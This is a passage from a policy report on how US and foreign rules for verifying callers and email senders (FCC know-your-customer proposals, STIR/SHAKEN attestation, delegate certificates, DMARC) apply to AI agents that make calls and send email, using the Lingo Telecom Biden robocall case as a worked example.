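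The FCC also asks whether to offer safe harbours, which would protect providers from penalties if they took certain steps. A provider might qualify by following baseline guidance, by having an accredited outside company verify identities, or by using an AI system that is good at spotting bad customers. In the Telnyx case, an outside vendor's automated screening let MarioCop through, which is a reason for caution about the last two options. A safe harbour would need to set a standard for the check, not just require one.

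Some of these requirements do not suit AI agents well. An agent usually runs in a data centre, so its IP address identifies a cloud company and reveals little about the principal's location. The examples of intended use are marketing, education and political campaigns, but a general-purpose assistant may phone a dentist and an airline on the same day. A new agent is also likely to have a new email address and no website of its own, so a legitimate one could raise some of the same red flags as a fraudster.

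Providers that face a large fine for each illegal call have a reason to reject customers who look at all unusual. Telnyx attached customers' complaints about its screening to its reply to the FCC to show how strict it already was. Checks could also burden small companies more, because they have fewer customers to spread the cost over. The FCC expects little extra cost because many providers already run checks, but it asks whether small ones need more time or lighter duties. It counts 3,576 of the 3,729 competitive local phone companies as small, though its limit of 1,500 employees includes some sizeable firms.

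### Evidence from countries that register SIM cards

More than 150 countries require people to show identification when they get a prepaid SIM card, though the United States, Britain and Canada do not. Experience with SIM registration is the best available evidence on some common objections to the FCC's plan, but it covers ordinary mobile phones, while most agents would use internet-based calling accounts.

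One objection to identity checks is that criminals will use false or stolen identities. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reviewed mandatory SIM registration in 2016 and found no empirical evidence that it reduces crime. Its members pay for registration, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but individual countries have had similar experiences. A 2022 law made registration compulsory in the Philippines, and the next year investigators told the Senate that they had registered a SIM with a photo of a monkey. South Korean carriers have checked customers' identities for years, but criminals there still buy phones registered in other people's names.

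These failures are due more to weak checks than to any flaw in checking itself. A provider that compared the customer's face with the photo on an identity document would have rejected the monkey. This comparison would also make a stolen identity harder to use, but it would not stop people who let a criminal register a phone in their name for money.

Collecting identity documents also puts customers' privacy at risk. Mexico set up a national register of mobile phone users in 2009 to fight extortion and kidnapping. Reported extortion kept rising, subscribers' data turned up for sale, and the government abolished the register about three years later. Crime was rising across Mexico at the time, so the increase doesn't prove that the register failed, but there is no sign in the figures that it helped. In 2022 Mexico's Supreme Court struck down a second register, which would have included biometric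 data. The FCC is not proposing a central register, but every provider would keep copies of identity documents for years after a customer left, and a thief could steal documents by breaking into any one provider.

Registration can also cut off people without identity documents. In April 2022 Nigeria ordered operators to block outgoing calls from any line not linked to a national identity number, which affected more than 70 million lines. The FCC's extra checks for high-volume customers are unlikely to do this, since most of them are businesses with the necessary documents. The basic requirements are riskier because they would cover every new customer, including someone who buys a prepaid phone with cash. The FCC asks whether prepaid customers should face different rules.

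The case for strict checks is much stronger for accounts that can make many calls than for ordinary phone lines, because an account with hundreds of numbers can be used to do a lot of damage before anyone notices. An agent that uses its principal's own number adds nobody new to the network.

### An agent that opens its own account

Since June 2026 an AI agent has been able to open a Telnyx account without human help. Telnyx (2026) says most agents used to give up at the email confirmation step. To sign up, an agent now solves a disguised maths problem meant to be easy for a language model and hard for a simple bot. If the agent has no mailbox, it creates one through a Telnyx service that runs on AgentMail. The agent then opens the confirmation link in its own inbox and receives a key that lets it use Telnyx's services.

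The agent gets a trial account that Telnyx owns, with a small amount of credit. Full know-your-customer (KYC) checks come later, when the agent's owner "links a real email". Telnyx argues that automatic signup does not conflict with accountability because the trial "caps the blast radius for a malicious AI agent".

Telnyx's documented limits on trial accounts support this argument. A trial account can exchange calls only with a phone number that the customer has verified. It can make two calls at once, each for up to ten minutes. Any artificial voice must begin with a notice that the call is automated and comes from Telnyx's platform, and a request to report abuse. An even more restricted stage before the trial allows at most ten text messages a day. Bandwidth, a competitor, similarly lets free-trial customers call and text only their own verified mobile number.

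If Telnyx applies the same limits to accounts that agents open for themselves, these accounts are nearly useless for fraud, because an agent can reach only people who have helped to verify a number. The trial also lets developers test an agent cheaply before they hand over any documents.

Much depends on what Telnyx requires before it lifts the trial limits. An email address alone is weak evidence of identity, especially when the agent can create one. But Telnyx told the FCC that it had required a government-issued ID for every new account since May 2024. If it still requires one before an agent can call strangers, the trial delays the identity check without letting an unverified customer call strangers. If a working email address and a payment card are enough, an agent could call strangers with no verified person behind it.

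The April proposal would probably not allow this arrangement, because it would require providers to get a customer's identity details before granting any access to their service. Telnyx might reply that it is the customer, since it owns the trial accounts, but this would turn the check into a formality. Exempting accounts that can reach only a verified number would be more honest and carry little risk.

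### Platforms that resell numbers

Most agents will probably get a number from a reseller such as AgentPhone rather than directly from a carrier. The carrier then depends on the reseller to know who the agent's principal is.

A reseller of phone numbers may learn little at signup about who is behind an agent. Under AgentPhone's signup instructions, the agent submits its human's email address, AgentPhone sends a six-digit code there, and the agent asks the human for the code. Once the agent enters it, AgentPhone creates an account, buys a US number and lets the agent make calls and send texts. These steps establish only that someone can read the inbox, and an agent with its own mailbox could give that address and read the code itself. AgentPhone may learn more from payment details or later checks, but the instructions don't require an identity document before the first call.

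The Cloud Communications Alliance, an industry group, suggested letting providers rely on KYC checks that another company has already done. In the April notice, the FCC declined for now, saying that "KYC portability" could open a loophole and might be as hard to comply with as the checks themselves. The concern about a loophole is reasonable because a reseller earns money from every customer it accepts, and a carrier that could rely on the reseller's word would have little reason to check the customer itself.

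For agents, though, the refusal causes a problem. If the carrier's "customer" is the platform, the carrier can stop after checking the platform's company papers, which leaves a gap in accountability because the person behind the agent stays unknown. If the customer is each person who uses the platform, the carrier has to repeat every check the platform has already done. A platform with a million users would then have to pass a million identity documents to its carrier, and to a second carrier if it used two, which would be expensive and bad for privacy.

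An accredited verifier, which the FCC mentions as a possible safe harbour, could avoid both problems. It would check a person's documents once and confirm the result to each company in the chain without sending copies. Unlike a reseller's, its income would not depend on selling calls, and it could lose its accreditation for careless work. The FCC's objection to portability applies much less here.

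A platform that resells calling may also count as a phone company, in which case it has its own KYC duty and must be listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database. The carrier must then "know its upstream provider", or KYUP. The current rule requires the carrier to take "reasonable and effective steps" to make sure that a provider whose calls it accepts is not using it to carry "a high volume of illegal traffic". This wording suits mass robocalls, but a platform whose users each make a few fraudulent calls could stay below that volume.

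The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice adopted on May 20, proposes specific know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) requirements so that providers which enable illegal calls lose access to the network. It also proposes clearer definitions of "provider", a term it already uses to include resellers of internet calling that own no network equipment. Clear definitions would help with agents, because a platform, its channel provider and the carrier can each believe that someone else must check the principal.

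Another idea is to limit resale. In *Combatting Illegal Robocalls Through FCC Numbering Policies* (2026), INCOMPAS, which represents smaller competitors of the big phone companies, opposes a "single-level resale limit", under which a number could presumably pass through only one reseller. It argues that better certification would achieve as much and that the FCC has no authority to set such a limit. A limit would shorten the chain between a carrier and an agent's principal, but it could also shut out start-ups that rent numbers from another reseller, even those that check their customers well.

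### Who may obtain numbers directly

Since 2015, internet-based phone companies have been able to apply to the FCC for permission to get blocks of numbers without going through a traditional carrier. Companies that got permission before August 8, 2024, faced lighter requirements than later applicants. Under an order the FCC adopted in December 2025, these older permit holders must now meet the same obligations and make the same disclosures and certifications as new applicants, according to the agency's compliance guide (2026). The rules took effect on March 19, 2026, with a separate compliance date for the certifications (Roth Jackson, *FCC Adopts Certification Obligations for I-VoIP Providers*, 2026).

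Telnyx objects to one of the certifications, which concerns past investigations by the FCC or other authorities. It fears that the FCC could withhold numbers from a company over an unproven accusation. A carrier can hardly do business without numbers, so losing access to them could hurt it more than a fine.

In the December order, the FCC also asked whether it should refuse numbers to companies on its Covered List of national security risks, according to Wiley Rein's *FCC Imposes New Requirements on VoIP Service Providers with Direct Access* (2025). On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to US numbers. The aim is to prevent scam calls and Chinese espionage, according to Phillips's *Fed up with robocalls?* (2026). New and existing permit holders will also have to make national security certifications, according to Telecompaper's *FCC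 adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

The rules and proposals are at different stages.

| Measure | Who must check whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General KYC duty | Originating provider checks its customers | In force |
| April 2026 KYC notice | The same, with specified data and proof | Apparently still a proposal |
| General KYUP duty | Provider checks other providers whose calls it accepts | In force |
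| May 2026 KYUP notice | The same, with specific requirements | Apparently still a proposal |
| December 2025 order on numbers | FCC checks companies with older permits | Final, in effect since March 2026 |
| November 2026 order on numbers | FCC checks for national security risks | Adopted |

The two orders on numbers are the firmest of the recent changes, but they do the least to identify the people behind agents. They require screening of the companies at the top of the supply chain, but AgentPhone and similar firms can rent numbers from a company that has passed the screening. The orders will mainly affect agents indirectly, if carriers that fear losing their numbers become stricter with the platforms they supply.

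### Mailboxes

No comparable duty applies to AgentMail or other mailbox companies. The FCC bases its KYC rule partly on its control over phone numbers and partly on a law against caller ID spoofing, and neither covers email. A mailbox company can ask for identification or leave the choice to the customer, as AgentMail does by making the link to a human owner optional.

The closest equivalent applies to domain names. Under their contracts with ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, companies that sell domains must collect contact details and confirm that either the email address or the phone number works. European Union law goes further and requires procedures to verify registration data. But both apply to the domain's owner. An agent with an address on AgentMail's default domain doesn't register its own domain, so these checks identify only AgentMail.

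A duty on mailbox companies modelled on telephone KYC would also be easier to avoid. An agent can run its own mail server instead, as Tenner said it did when it wrote to Bruce Schneier. Identity checks would mostly affect customers who prefer a reliable commercial service, including whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous.

However, unverified mailboxes weaken the checks on phone numbers, because many companies treat an email address as evidence that a person is behind an account. AgentPhone's emailed code is an example of this problem. Phone companies can solve it without a new rule for email by refusing to accept an inbox as proof of identity when a customer asks to call strangers.

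## Signing calls so that the number can be trusted

Checks on who gets a phone number do not stop anyone else from spoofing it. US phone companies try to prevent this with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for digitally signing the caller ID of calls on internet-based networks. The signing company also gives each call an attestation level of A, B or C, based on what it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number.

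### How a call gets its signature

An internet-based call starts with a message, known as a SIP INVITE, that asks the network to connect one number to another. The caller's equipment can fill in the calling number, so without a further check, a caller can spoof a number simply by entering a false one.

The originating provider adds a small token called a PASSporT. It contains the calling number, the number called, the time, the attestation level and a reference code that helps investigators find the source. The provider signs the token with a private key that only it should have. Any company that handles the call can read the token, although the FCC describes the signing as encryption. The signature only makes later changes detectable.

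The call request contains the token and the web address of the provider's certificate, a digital document that ties the provider's identity to a public key. Anyone can use that key to check the provider's signatures.

The recipient's phone company downloads the certificate, confirms that an approved body issued it, and checks the signature. It also compares the numbers in the token with those in the call request and rejects a token that is too old, so a fraudster can't reuse a signature from another call. If all the checks pass, the company knows which provider vouched for the call and at what level. It can feed this result into call analytics, the software used to block calls or label them as spam. Some phones also show the recipient a check mark.

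Call signing works only on internet-based networks. Older telephone equipment cannot carry the token, so a call that passes through even one old segment can arrive unsigned.

### Who issues and revokes certificates

An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the policies. The company iconectiv administers them and gives each qualifying phone company a permit, confusingly also called a token. The phone company shows this permit to one of 11 certification authorities, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, so the phone company must show its permit again to get a new one.

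To qualify for a certificate to sign calls, a phone company must have filed a revenue form with the FCC, hold an industry company code, and appear in the Robocall Mitigation Database. A company can meet all three requirements without showing that it is honest. More than 1,900 companies had qualified by the end of 2025, including over 550 that year, after the FCC ordered providers to sign with their own certificates rather than another company's.

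Providers that sign calls carelessly have had little reason to fear losing their certificates. According to the FCC, the governance authority has never permanently revoked a permit for bad signing on its own initiative. It contacted some companies after complaints, and they corrected the problem. The FCC also knows of no certification authority that the governance authority has suspended or removed. Providers lose permits more easily over paperwork. In 2025, iconectiv revoked 99 permits for unpaid fees and 99 for missing revenue data, and later restored 60 of them. Seven companies faced revocation because the FCC had removed them from its database.

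### What the levels mean

The technical standard sets three conditions for an A. A provider that meets only the first two must give a B.

| Condition | A (full) | B (partial) | C (gateway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based network | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
| It has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify the customer | Yes | Yes | No |
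| It has established a verified association between the customer and the calling number | Yes | No | No |

A C attestation is meant for a provider that has no relationship with whoever started the call, such as one that receives calls from abroad. The standard also allows a C when a provider cannot meet the conditions for an A or B. But the governance authority's guidance lists a C from an originating provider as an example of an improper attestation. So an originating provider that doesn't know its customer well enough for a B has no clearly correct level to give. The provider would be sensible not to carry the call until it knows more.

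The condition that separates an A from a B is the vaguest one. The standard lets each provider decide what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number, with only a warning that the provider's reputation may depend on how rigorous it is.

### An agent that uses two phone companies

Suppose a plumbing firm has an agent that phones customers about their appointments. The firm rents the agent's number from one phone company, Northline, so that customers who call back reach the agent. It sends the agent's outgoing calls through another company, Southline, which charges less.

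Southline has checked the firm's papers and puts the calls onto the network, so it meets the first two conditions. But it didn't assign the number, and nothing in its records connects the number to the firm. The call should normally get a B, even though the plumbers have the right to use the number. A B therefore means only that the signing company can't rule out spoofing.

Southline could try to fill the gap. The standard mentions a business agreement, or evidence that the customer has access to the number, as possible grounds for an A. To get that evidence, Southline might, for example, call the number and ask the firm to read back a code. Providers disagree about which methods are good enough.

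Resale widens the gap. If the plumbing firm signs up with an agent platform, the platform may get its phone service from a channel provider, which buys it from a wholesale carrier. As the originating provider, the wholesale carrier puts the call onto the network and signs it, but its customer is the channel provider. A technical report cited by the FCC says that in most such cases, the originating provider identifies only the reseller. The originating provider may not know who the caller is or who assigned the number.

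Resale can also make an A less informative. A wholesale carrier that assigned a block of numbers to a channel provider can argue that it knows its customer and that the customer has a right to every number in the block. The A then applies to the channel provider, and the plumbing firm may not have been checked. The token doesn't name the customer, so the recipient's phone company can't tell whether the A refers to the channel provider or the plumbing firm.

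Even an A based on careful checks proves only that the caller has a right to use the number. A scammer who rents a number under a real name can get one. The level doesn't indicate the purpose of the call, whether the caller is telling the truth, or whether the caller is human. When Google's Call for Me feature dials from a user's own number, the mobile carrier can sign the call exactly as if the user were speaking. The signature does identify the company that vouched for the call, which helps investigators trace it.

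### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and stopping robocalls, publishes the most regular statistics. They cover calls that hundreds of its customers receive from other phone companies. In August 2026, 54.8% of these calls arrived signed, the highest share the company had seen, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). Calls with an A made up 33.8% of the total, those with a B 5.7% and those with a C 8.0%. TransNexus doesn't explain why these shares add up to 47.5% rather than 54.8%.

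The A share has grown quickly. It was 25.2% in October 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025).

Across all signers, the level gives some indication of whether a call is a robocall. TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-level calls as robocalls in August, compared with 3.8% of B-level and 7.8% of C-level calls. But the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. A phone company that relied on the level alone would give many of these calls its highest trust. It would do better to also consider who signed the call, as the conferencing company ZipDX recommended to the FCC.

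Large carriers sign far more of their traffic than small ones. In 2025, 85% of traffic between seven of the largest US carriers was signed, and 93% of that had an A, according to TNS (2026), which sells call analytics. Among smaller carriers, only 17.5% was signed. TNS attributes the gap to older networks that smaller carriers have been slow to replace. The large carriers' share seems to have stopped rising, since it had already reached 85% in 2023, according to GSMA's *TNS 2024 Robocall Investigation Report* (2024).

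For a start-up that supplies agents with numbers, a call's route therefore matters as much as the quality of the start-up's checks. A call from a well-vetted agent can lose its signature on an old part of the network and arrive looking the same as a call nobody vouched for. TransNexus suspects that some signers route calls over old networks to remove their names from the calls.

### How often the levels are wrong

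Several industry groups have sent the FCC evidence of false attestations, which the agency summarised in its May 2026 notice. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed numbers belonging to 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation.

TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, which nobody has the right to use. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls, and other carriers gave an A to 57%. These ratings are particularly clear evidence of carelessness, because a provider can tell that a number is invalid without knowing anything about its customer.

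Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, reported that 48% of illegal calls had an A. This figure is harder to interpret because an illegal call can come from a number that the caller controls. One way to do this is with a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and places calls through them. The carrier signs the call with an A because it comes from one of its own subscribers, and it may be right that the caller controls the number.

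The FCC must report to Congress every three years on how well STIR/SHAKEN works. While preparing its second report, it asked whether to judge the system by its effect on illegally spoofed calls, or even on all illegal robocalls, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). The broader test would be hard to pass, because signatures were never meant to stop a scammer who uses a properly rented number.

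Of the thirteen companies and groups that commented, eight said that older networks undermine the system and five raised improper A-level attestations, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. T-Mobile said it had seen spoofed calls with A-level attestations. In their 2025 report, the FCC's staff acknowledged the problem of improper attestations and explained that call analytics use the attestation levels, so a wrong level can lead a phone company to label a scam as safe or a legitimate call as spam.

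### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in an AI clone of President Biden's voice. It used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told people to save their vote for the November election. The caller ID showed the number of a prominent New Hampshire Democrat who had nothing to do with the call.

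Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, arranged it. He was working at the time for the campaign of Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals. Kramer hired Life Corporation, a political marketing firm in Texas, to send the calls, and the firm used the phone company Lingo Telecom, according to CyberScoop. Lingo told the FCC that it had transmitted 3,978 of the roughly 9,581 calls.

Lingo signed all 3,978 calls with an A. JD Supra's *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI to Generate Voice Messages* explains that Lingo knew its customer, Life Corporation, but had not checked whether that company's own customers had a right to the number. It relied on Life Corporation's general assurance about the numbers it used. This is the same gap as in the plumbing example, except that here the claim to the number was false.

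When the FCC (2024) proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo in May 2024, it argued that the wrong level had made other phone companies less likely to recognise the calls as possibly spoofed. Signing the calls with a B might not have stopped them either, since phone companies deliver plenty of legitimate calls with a B. But the B would have been accurate, and analytics software could have combined it with other warning signs.

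Lingo settled on August 21, 2024. The FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024) sets out the consent decree, which ended the investigation in return for a payment and changes at the company. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, or about $250 for each call it had signed wrongly. The FCC now proposes to charge ten times as much per call for failures to check customers.

The decree's conditions may matter more than the payment. Lingo must use independent records to confirm the identity and line of business of every customer and upstream provider, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024). It may give a call an A only if Lingo itself gave the caller the number. The company also had to appoint a compliance officer within 30 days and train its employees within 60, and it must send the FCC regular reports for three years, according to the law firm Michalsons.

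Under the rule on A-level attestations, Southline could never give the plumbing firm's calls an A, however good the firm's evidence. The rule is reasonable for a company that has already accepted false assurances. Applied to every provider, it would push agent platforms to buy numbers and outgoing calls from the same company, which would reduce competition but make A-level attestations much easier to trust.

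The people and companies further up the chain fared differently. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Kramer admitted to arranging the calls, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of every charge, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*, 2025).

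The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer and three companies. Kramer never appeared in court, and a federal judge ruled against him by default. Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting Corporation settled. The *Consent Judgment* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire covers claims under the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA (the main US law on automated calls) and state election law. In it, the two companies acknowledge that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

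The case involved a recording, but an agent's calls could pass through the same chain of companies. If the agent told each voter something different, investigators would have much less to compare.

### What the FCC proposed in May 2026

In its May 2026 notice, the FCC says it believes improper attestations result mainly from unclear standards and dishonest providers. It proposes to write the three levels and their conditions into its own rules, and to specify what a provider must do to meet them.

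To show that it knows its customer, a provider would have to comply with the know-your-customer rules, or with the matching rules on upstream providers if the customer is a reseller. It could show that the customer has a right to the number either by having assigned the number itself or by accepting a delegate certificate, a digital proof from the company that assigned it.

A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would not be enough, which rules out Lingo's method. A provider also could not give an A to a number on a do-not-originate list, which contains numbers that no genuine call should come from. The FCC asks whether to accept a promise that lists the specific numbers. A list would be easier to check than a general promise, but a dishonest customer could include someone else's number.

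The FCC would also ban providers from deliberately giving a level that is too high or too low. ZipDX submitted evidence that some providers use a low level to attract less scrutiny. Providers also could not sell better levels or use worse ones to punish a customer, so a carrier couldn't make an A for an agent's calls depend on buying its premium service.

To deal with resale, the FCC proposes that the company serving the caller directly decide the level, even if a carrier further along signs the call. For an agent's call, that company might be the channel provider or the platform, depending on which counts as a phone company. It can know the principal, but it also earns money from the principal's calls, so the proposal will work only if the FCC punishes false levels.

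Other proposals aim to get more calls signed. Carriers could no longer accept unsigned calls over internet-based connections, and the FCC wants to stop companies from routing calls over older networks to remove the signature. The governance authority would have to examine companies more closely before giving them permits, seek out information about bad signers, and report to the FCC every quarter. The FCC asks whether ten business days is a reasonable deadline for acting on evidence. The MarioCop accounts at Telnyx made all their calls in less than a day, so the option of immediate suspension in serious cases seems necessary.

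More worryingly, the FCC asks in the notice whether it should forbid phone companies to block A-level calls or label them as spam once the levels are more reliable. This would help legitimate businesses whose calls are mistakenly labelled as spam. But an agent that harasses an office from its principal's own number would also qualify for an A, and behavioural analytics may be a phone company's only tool against it.

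### Delegate certificates

With a delegate certificate, the plumbing firm's calls could get an A without the firm changing phone companies. Northline, which assigned the number, would issue a certificate covering only that number. The firm, or the platform acting for it, would sign each call request with the certificate. Southline would check the signature and could then give the call an A, because Northline would have confirmed the firm's right to use the number.

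The method suits agents well because an agent platform may use several carriers for the same number. It also records who assigned the number. The FCC asks whether this would make it possible to hold the assigning company responsible for illegal calls. If so, Northline would have a reason to check the firm despite earning nothing from the outgoing calls.

In 2024 the FCC declined to require originating providers to accept delegate certificates, partly because it had too little evidence on the costs and benefits. It is now asking whether to require this and how widely providers already use the certificates. It also hasn't decided whether businesses that aren't phone companies can hold them, although the technical standard allows it. If they can't, only platforms that count as phone companies could use the certificates directly.

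A certificate held by more companies is also easier to steal. A thief who breaks into an ordinary calling account can place calls only through that account's provider, while one who steals the key to a delegate certificate could use the number through any provider that accepts the certificate. Certificates that expire after a few hours or days would limit the damage.

Accountability depends heavily on whose name is on the certificate. A separate certificate for each principal would be more useful than one covering all of a platform's numbers, which would have the same weakness as an A-level attestation that vouches only for a reseller. VESPER, a standard still in development, builds on delegate certificates and would confirm a person's or company's right to a number after someone has vetted them.

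### Showing a name, and marking a call as made by an AI

Recipients don't see most of this. Some see a check mark, which they may take to mean that the call is honest. In October 2025 the FCC therefore proposed that a phone company that shows an A-level mark on a customer's phone must also show a verified name or other verified information about the caller (Federal Register, 2025). Phone companies could still choose to show neither.

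The caller names that phones display today often come from older databases, which Numeracle describes as unverified and easy to spoof. The FCC asks about replacing them with Rich Call Data, an extension of STIR/SHAKEN that puts the caller's name, logo and reason for calling into signed data. An industry scheme called Branded Calling ID already uses Rich Call Data and has outside companies vet callers. T-Mobile and Verizon have added the scheme to their networks.

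In one survey the FCC cites, 73% of people said they would answer a call that showed the caller's name, and 78% said they would if it also showed a logo and a reason for the call. People who make money from branded calls also supplied some of the other figures, and people may not do what they say in a survey. But it is plausible that people answer more calls when they can see who is calling, since few like to answer an unknown number.

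It's less clear whose name an agent's call should show. If Gemini phones a restaurant and the call shows "Google", the staff would know which company to complain to, and could verify the caller more easily than with Google's published list of numbers. Showing the diner's name would let them know whose booking it is, but many people would not want a platform to send their name to every business it calls. Showing the platform's name and the reason for the call, such as a booking request, seems a fair compromise for consumer assistants. A company's agent should show the company's name, because the recipient has to decide whether to deal with that company.

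The token that phone companies now sign has no field for whether the caller is a person or software. The proposed rules on attestation levels would not add one, because they concern only the customer and the number. The reason field in Rich Call Data could carry a phrase like "AI assistant, table booking" without any change to the levels. Recipients and their phones could rely on it more easily if all platforms used the same wording or a fixed code.

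Such a mark would have an advantage over a spoken introduction because it would arrive before anyone picks up. A restaurant could send marked calls to an automated booking line and keep its staff free for other callers. A government office could put marked calls in a separate queue.

Carriers could not verify the AI mark the way they verify a number, because they usually don't know whether software is speaking. They would have to take the platform's word. The FCC's separate proposal to tell people when a call comes from abroad is easier to carry out, because the US carrier that receives the call from a foreign one knows where it came from. Fraudsters would leave the AI mark off, so people should treat it as useful when it is there and draw no conclusion when it isn't.

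Honest platforms might also leave the mark off if recipients reject every marked call. Tenner, the agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier, complained of the same problem with websites. Platforms are more likely to use the mark if it brings some benefit, such as access to a booking line that works at night.

### Canada, France and Britain

Canada's regulator, the CRTC, has required phone companies to sign and verify internet-based calls since November 2021, using the same three levels as the United States and a governance authority of its own. Calls between the two countries are harder to verify, because each country's phone companies trust certificates from their own system. Without a link between the systems, an A-level rating on an agent's call can be much less useful when the call crosses the border. By the end of 2025, the US governance authority (STI-GA) and iconectiv had largely agreed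 on how to automate checks of US calls that end in Canada, and STI-GA expected the change to be ready early in 2026.

A 2020 French law requires phone companies to cut off calls whose caller ID they cannot authenticate, and they began doing this for calls from French landline numbers in October 2024. A channel provider whose calls lack a valid signature therefore risks having no service to sell in France, whereas it loses little in the United States, where unsigned calls usually still go through. Under the stricter French rule, a technical fault can also block a genuine call.

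Another way to identify a type of call before the recipient answers is to reserve numbers for it. Since 2023, France has required companies that make sales calls from automated platforms to use numbers from special ranges, such as those that begin with 0162. A similar range for AI agents would need no new data in the token and would work on any phone. But it would not cover an agent that uses its principal's number, and people could block the whole range with a single setting, which would also block calls they might have wanted.

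Britain's regulator, Ofcom, consulted on a call-signing system like STIR/SHAKEN and announced in February 2024 that it would not go ahead for the time being. Much of the British network still used older equipment, and Ofcom thought other measures could reduce spoofing sooner. It relies mainly on telling phone companies to block calls from abroad that display a British number, with exceptions such as calls from customers who are travelling.

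This is much cheaper than a national system of certificates and deals with a common kind of spoofing, but it does little about calls that start inside Britain. If an agent platform in London displays someone else's number, the restaurant's phone company receives no signed statement of who put the call onto the network. It has only the name of the last carrier that handled the call.

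## Authenticating and registering senders of email and texts

Because no originating provider vouches for an email's sender, recipients' mail servers rely on records that domain owners publish. Texts have no comparable check, so the United States, Singapore and Australia rely on registering senders in advance.

### Three checks on one email

Suppose a small printing company called Hartley uses an agent to request quotes from caterers. The agent writes from events@hartley.example to a caterer who uses Gmail.

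The agent's mail server contacts Gmail's server and gives a return address for delivery failures. The caterer normally doesn't see this address. Gmail looks up the address's domain in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains, where the domain's owner has listed the servers that may send its mail. A message from one of those servers passes SPF (Sender Policy Framework).

The message also carries a digital signature covering its body and some of the lines above it, such as the sender and subject. To check this signature under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), Gmail fetches the signing domain's public key from the same directory. If the check passes, someone with that domain's private key signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since.

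Neither SPF nor DKIM requires the domain it checks to match the one in the "From" line, the address the caterer sees. A fraudster could therefore pass both with their own domain and still put a bank's address in the "From" line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version of a standard that closes this gap. DMARC requires the domain in the "From" line to match, or "align" with, a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed alignment also accepts two that belong to the same organisation's domain, such as mail.hartley.example and hartley.example.

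A domain's owner can ask receiving servers to reject mail that fails DMARC, treat it as suspicious, or do nothing special. Receivers don't have to comply, and they have good reason to be careful because genuine mail fails too. Forwarding often breaks SPF, since the forwarding server isn't on the sender's list, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks DKIM. DMARCPulse's *Why 46% of All Emails Fail DMARC* attributes much of the failure to "friendly fire". Its headline figure comes from an analysis of 450 million emails by the internet company Cloudflare.

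Suppose a scammer buys the domain hartley-events.example for a few dollars and publishes the right records. Their emails will pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC, because these checks establish only that the domain's owner allowed the message, and the scammer is the owner. Herr and Levine state that DMARC does not address lookalike domains. It also doesn't cover the display name, the free text that many phones show in place of the address, so a scammer could write "Hartley Events" there and use any domain.

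Email authentication checks verify only that someone controls the domain, not who that person is. An A-level attestation for a phone call has the same limit. Companies that sell agent mailboxes sometimes promise more. *Email as Identity for AI Agents*, a post by Singh on AgentMail's blog, says that people who hear from an agent are trusting "an entity verified through the same identity layer humans use".

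### The provider's domain or the principal's own

Hartley's agent could instead use an address on its channel provider's shared domain. The message would pass the same checks, but they would authenticate the provider's domain rather than Hartley's.

| | Channel provider's shared domain | Hartley's own domain |
|---|---|---|
| What a DMARC pass establishes | The provider allowed the message | Hartley allowed the message |
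| Whose reputation suffers if the agent sends spam | The provider's, and so that of its other customers | Hartley's, which can affect its invoices and staff email |
| Whom the caterer can identify | The provider | Hartley, if the domain is known to be its own |
| Who can stop the agent | The provider or Hartley | Hartley or the provider |

A sender's reputation is a mailbox company's record of how that sender has used email, which helps the company decide whether new mail goes to the inbox or the spam folder. Herr and Levine explain that a DMARC pass lets the company attach this record to the domain in the "From" line. On a shared domain, Perera's claim that an agent with its own address keeps a separate reputation can be only partly true. One customer's spam can push everyone's mail towards the spam folder, and a scammer who has just signed up benefits from the other customers' good behaviour.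 Giving each customer its own domain, as Perera advises, is better protection.

DMARC also doesn't authenticate individual addresses, only domains. If two agents have addresses on the same domain, Gmail can't use DMARC to detect whether one has sent email from the other's address. It has to rely on the agents' email provider to prevent that.

A shared domain has one advantage for the caterer, which is that the provider is an established company with something to lose, and a complaint to it can get the mailbox closed. The iLands emails all came from iLands.app, so recipients knew where to complain and could block the whole platform with one filter, but they couldn't find out who had set up any particular agent. Recipients can tell immediately who is behind an email from Hartley's well-known domain. If the domain was registered last week under a false name, they can't tell any better than they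 could with a shared domain, and they may have no provider to complain to.

A firm that worries about its reputation might put its agent on a subdomain, such as agents.hartley.example. This makes the agent's mail easy to recognise and filter, and the mail still aligns with the firm's main domain. However, a subdomain does not fully separate the agent's mail from the firm's, because Gmail counts mail from a domain and its subdomains together when it decides whether a sender is large, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

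### What the big mailbox companies require

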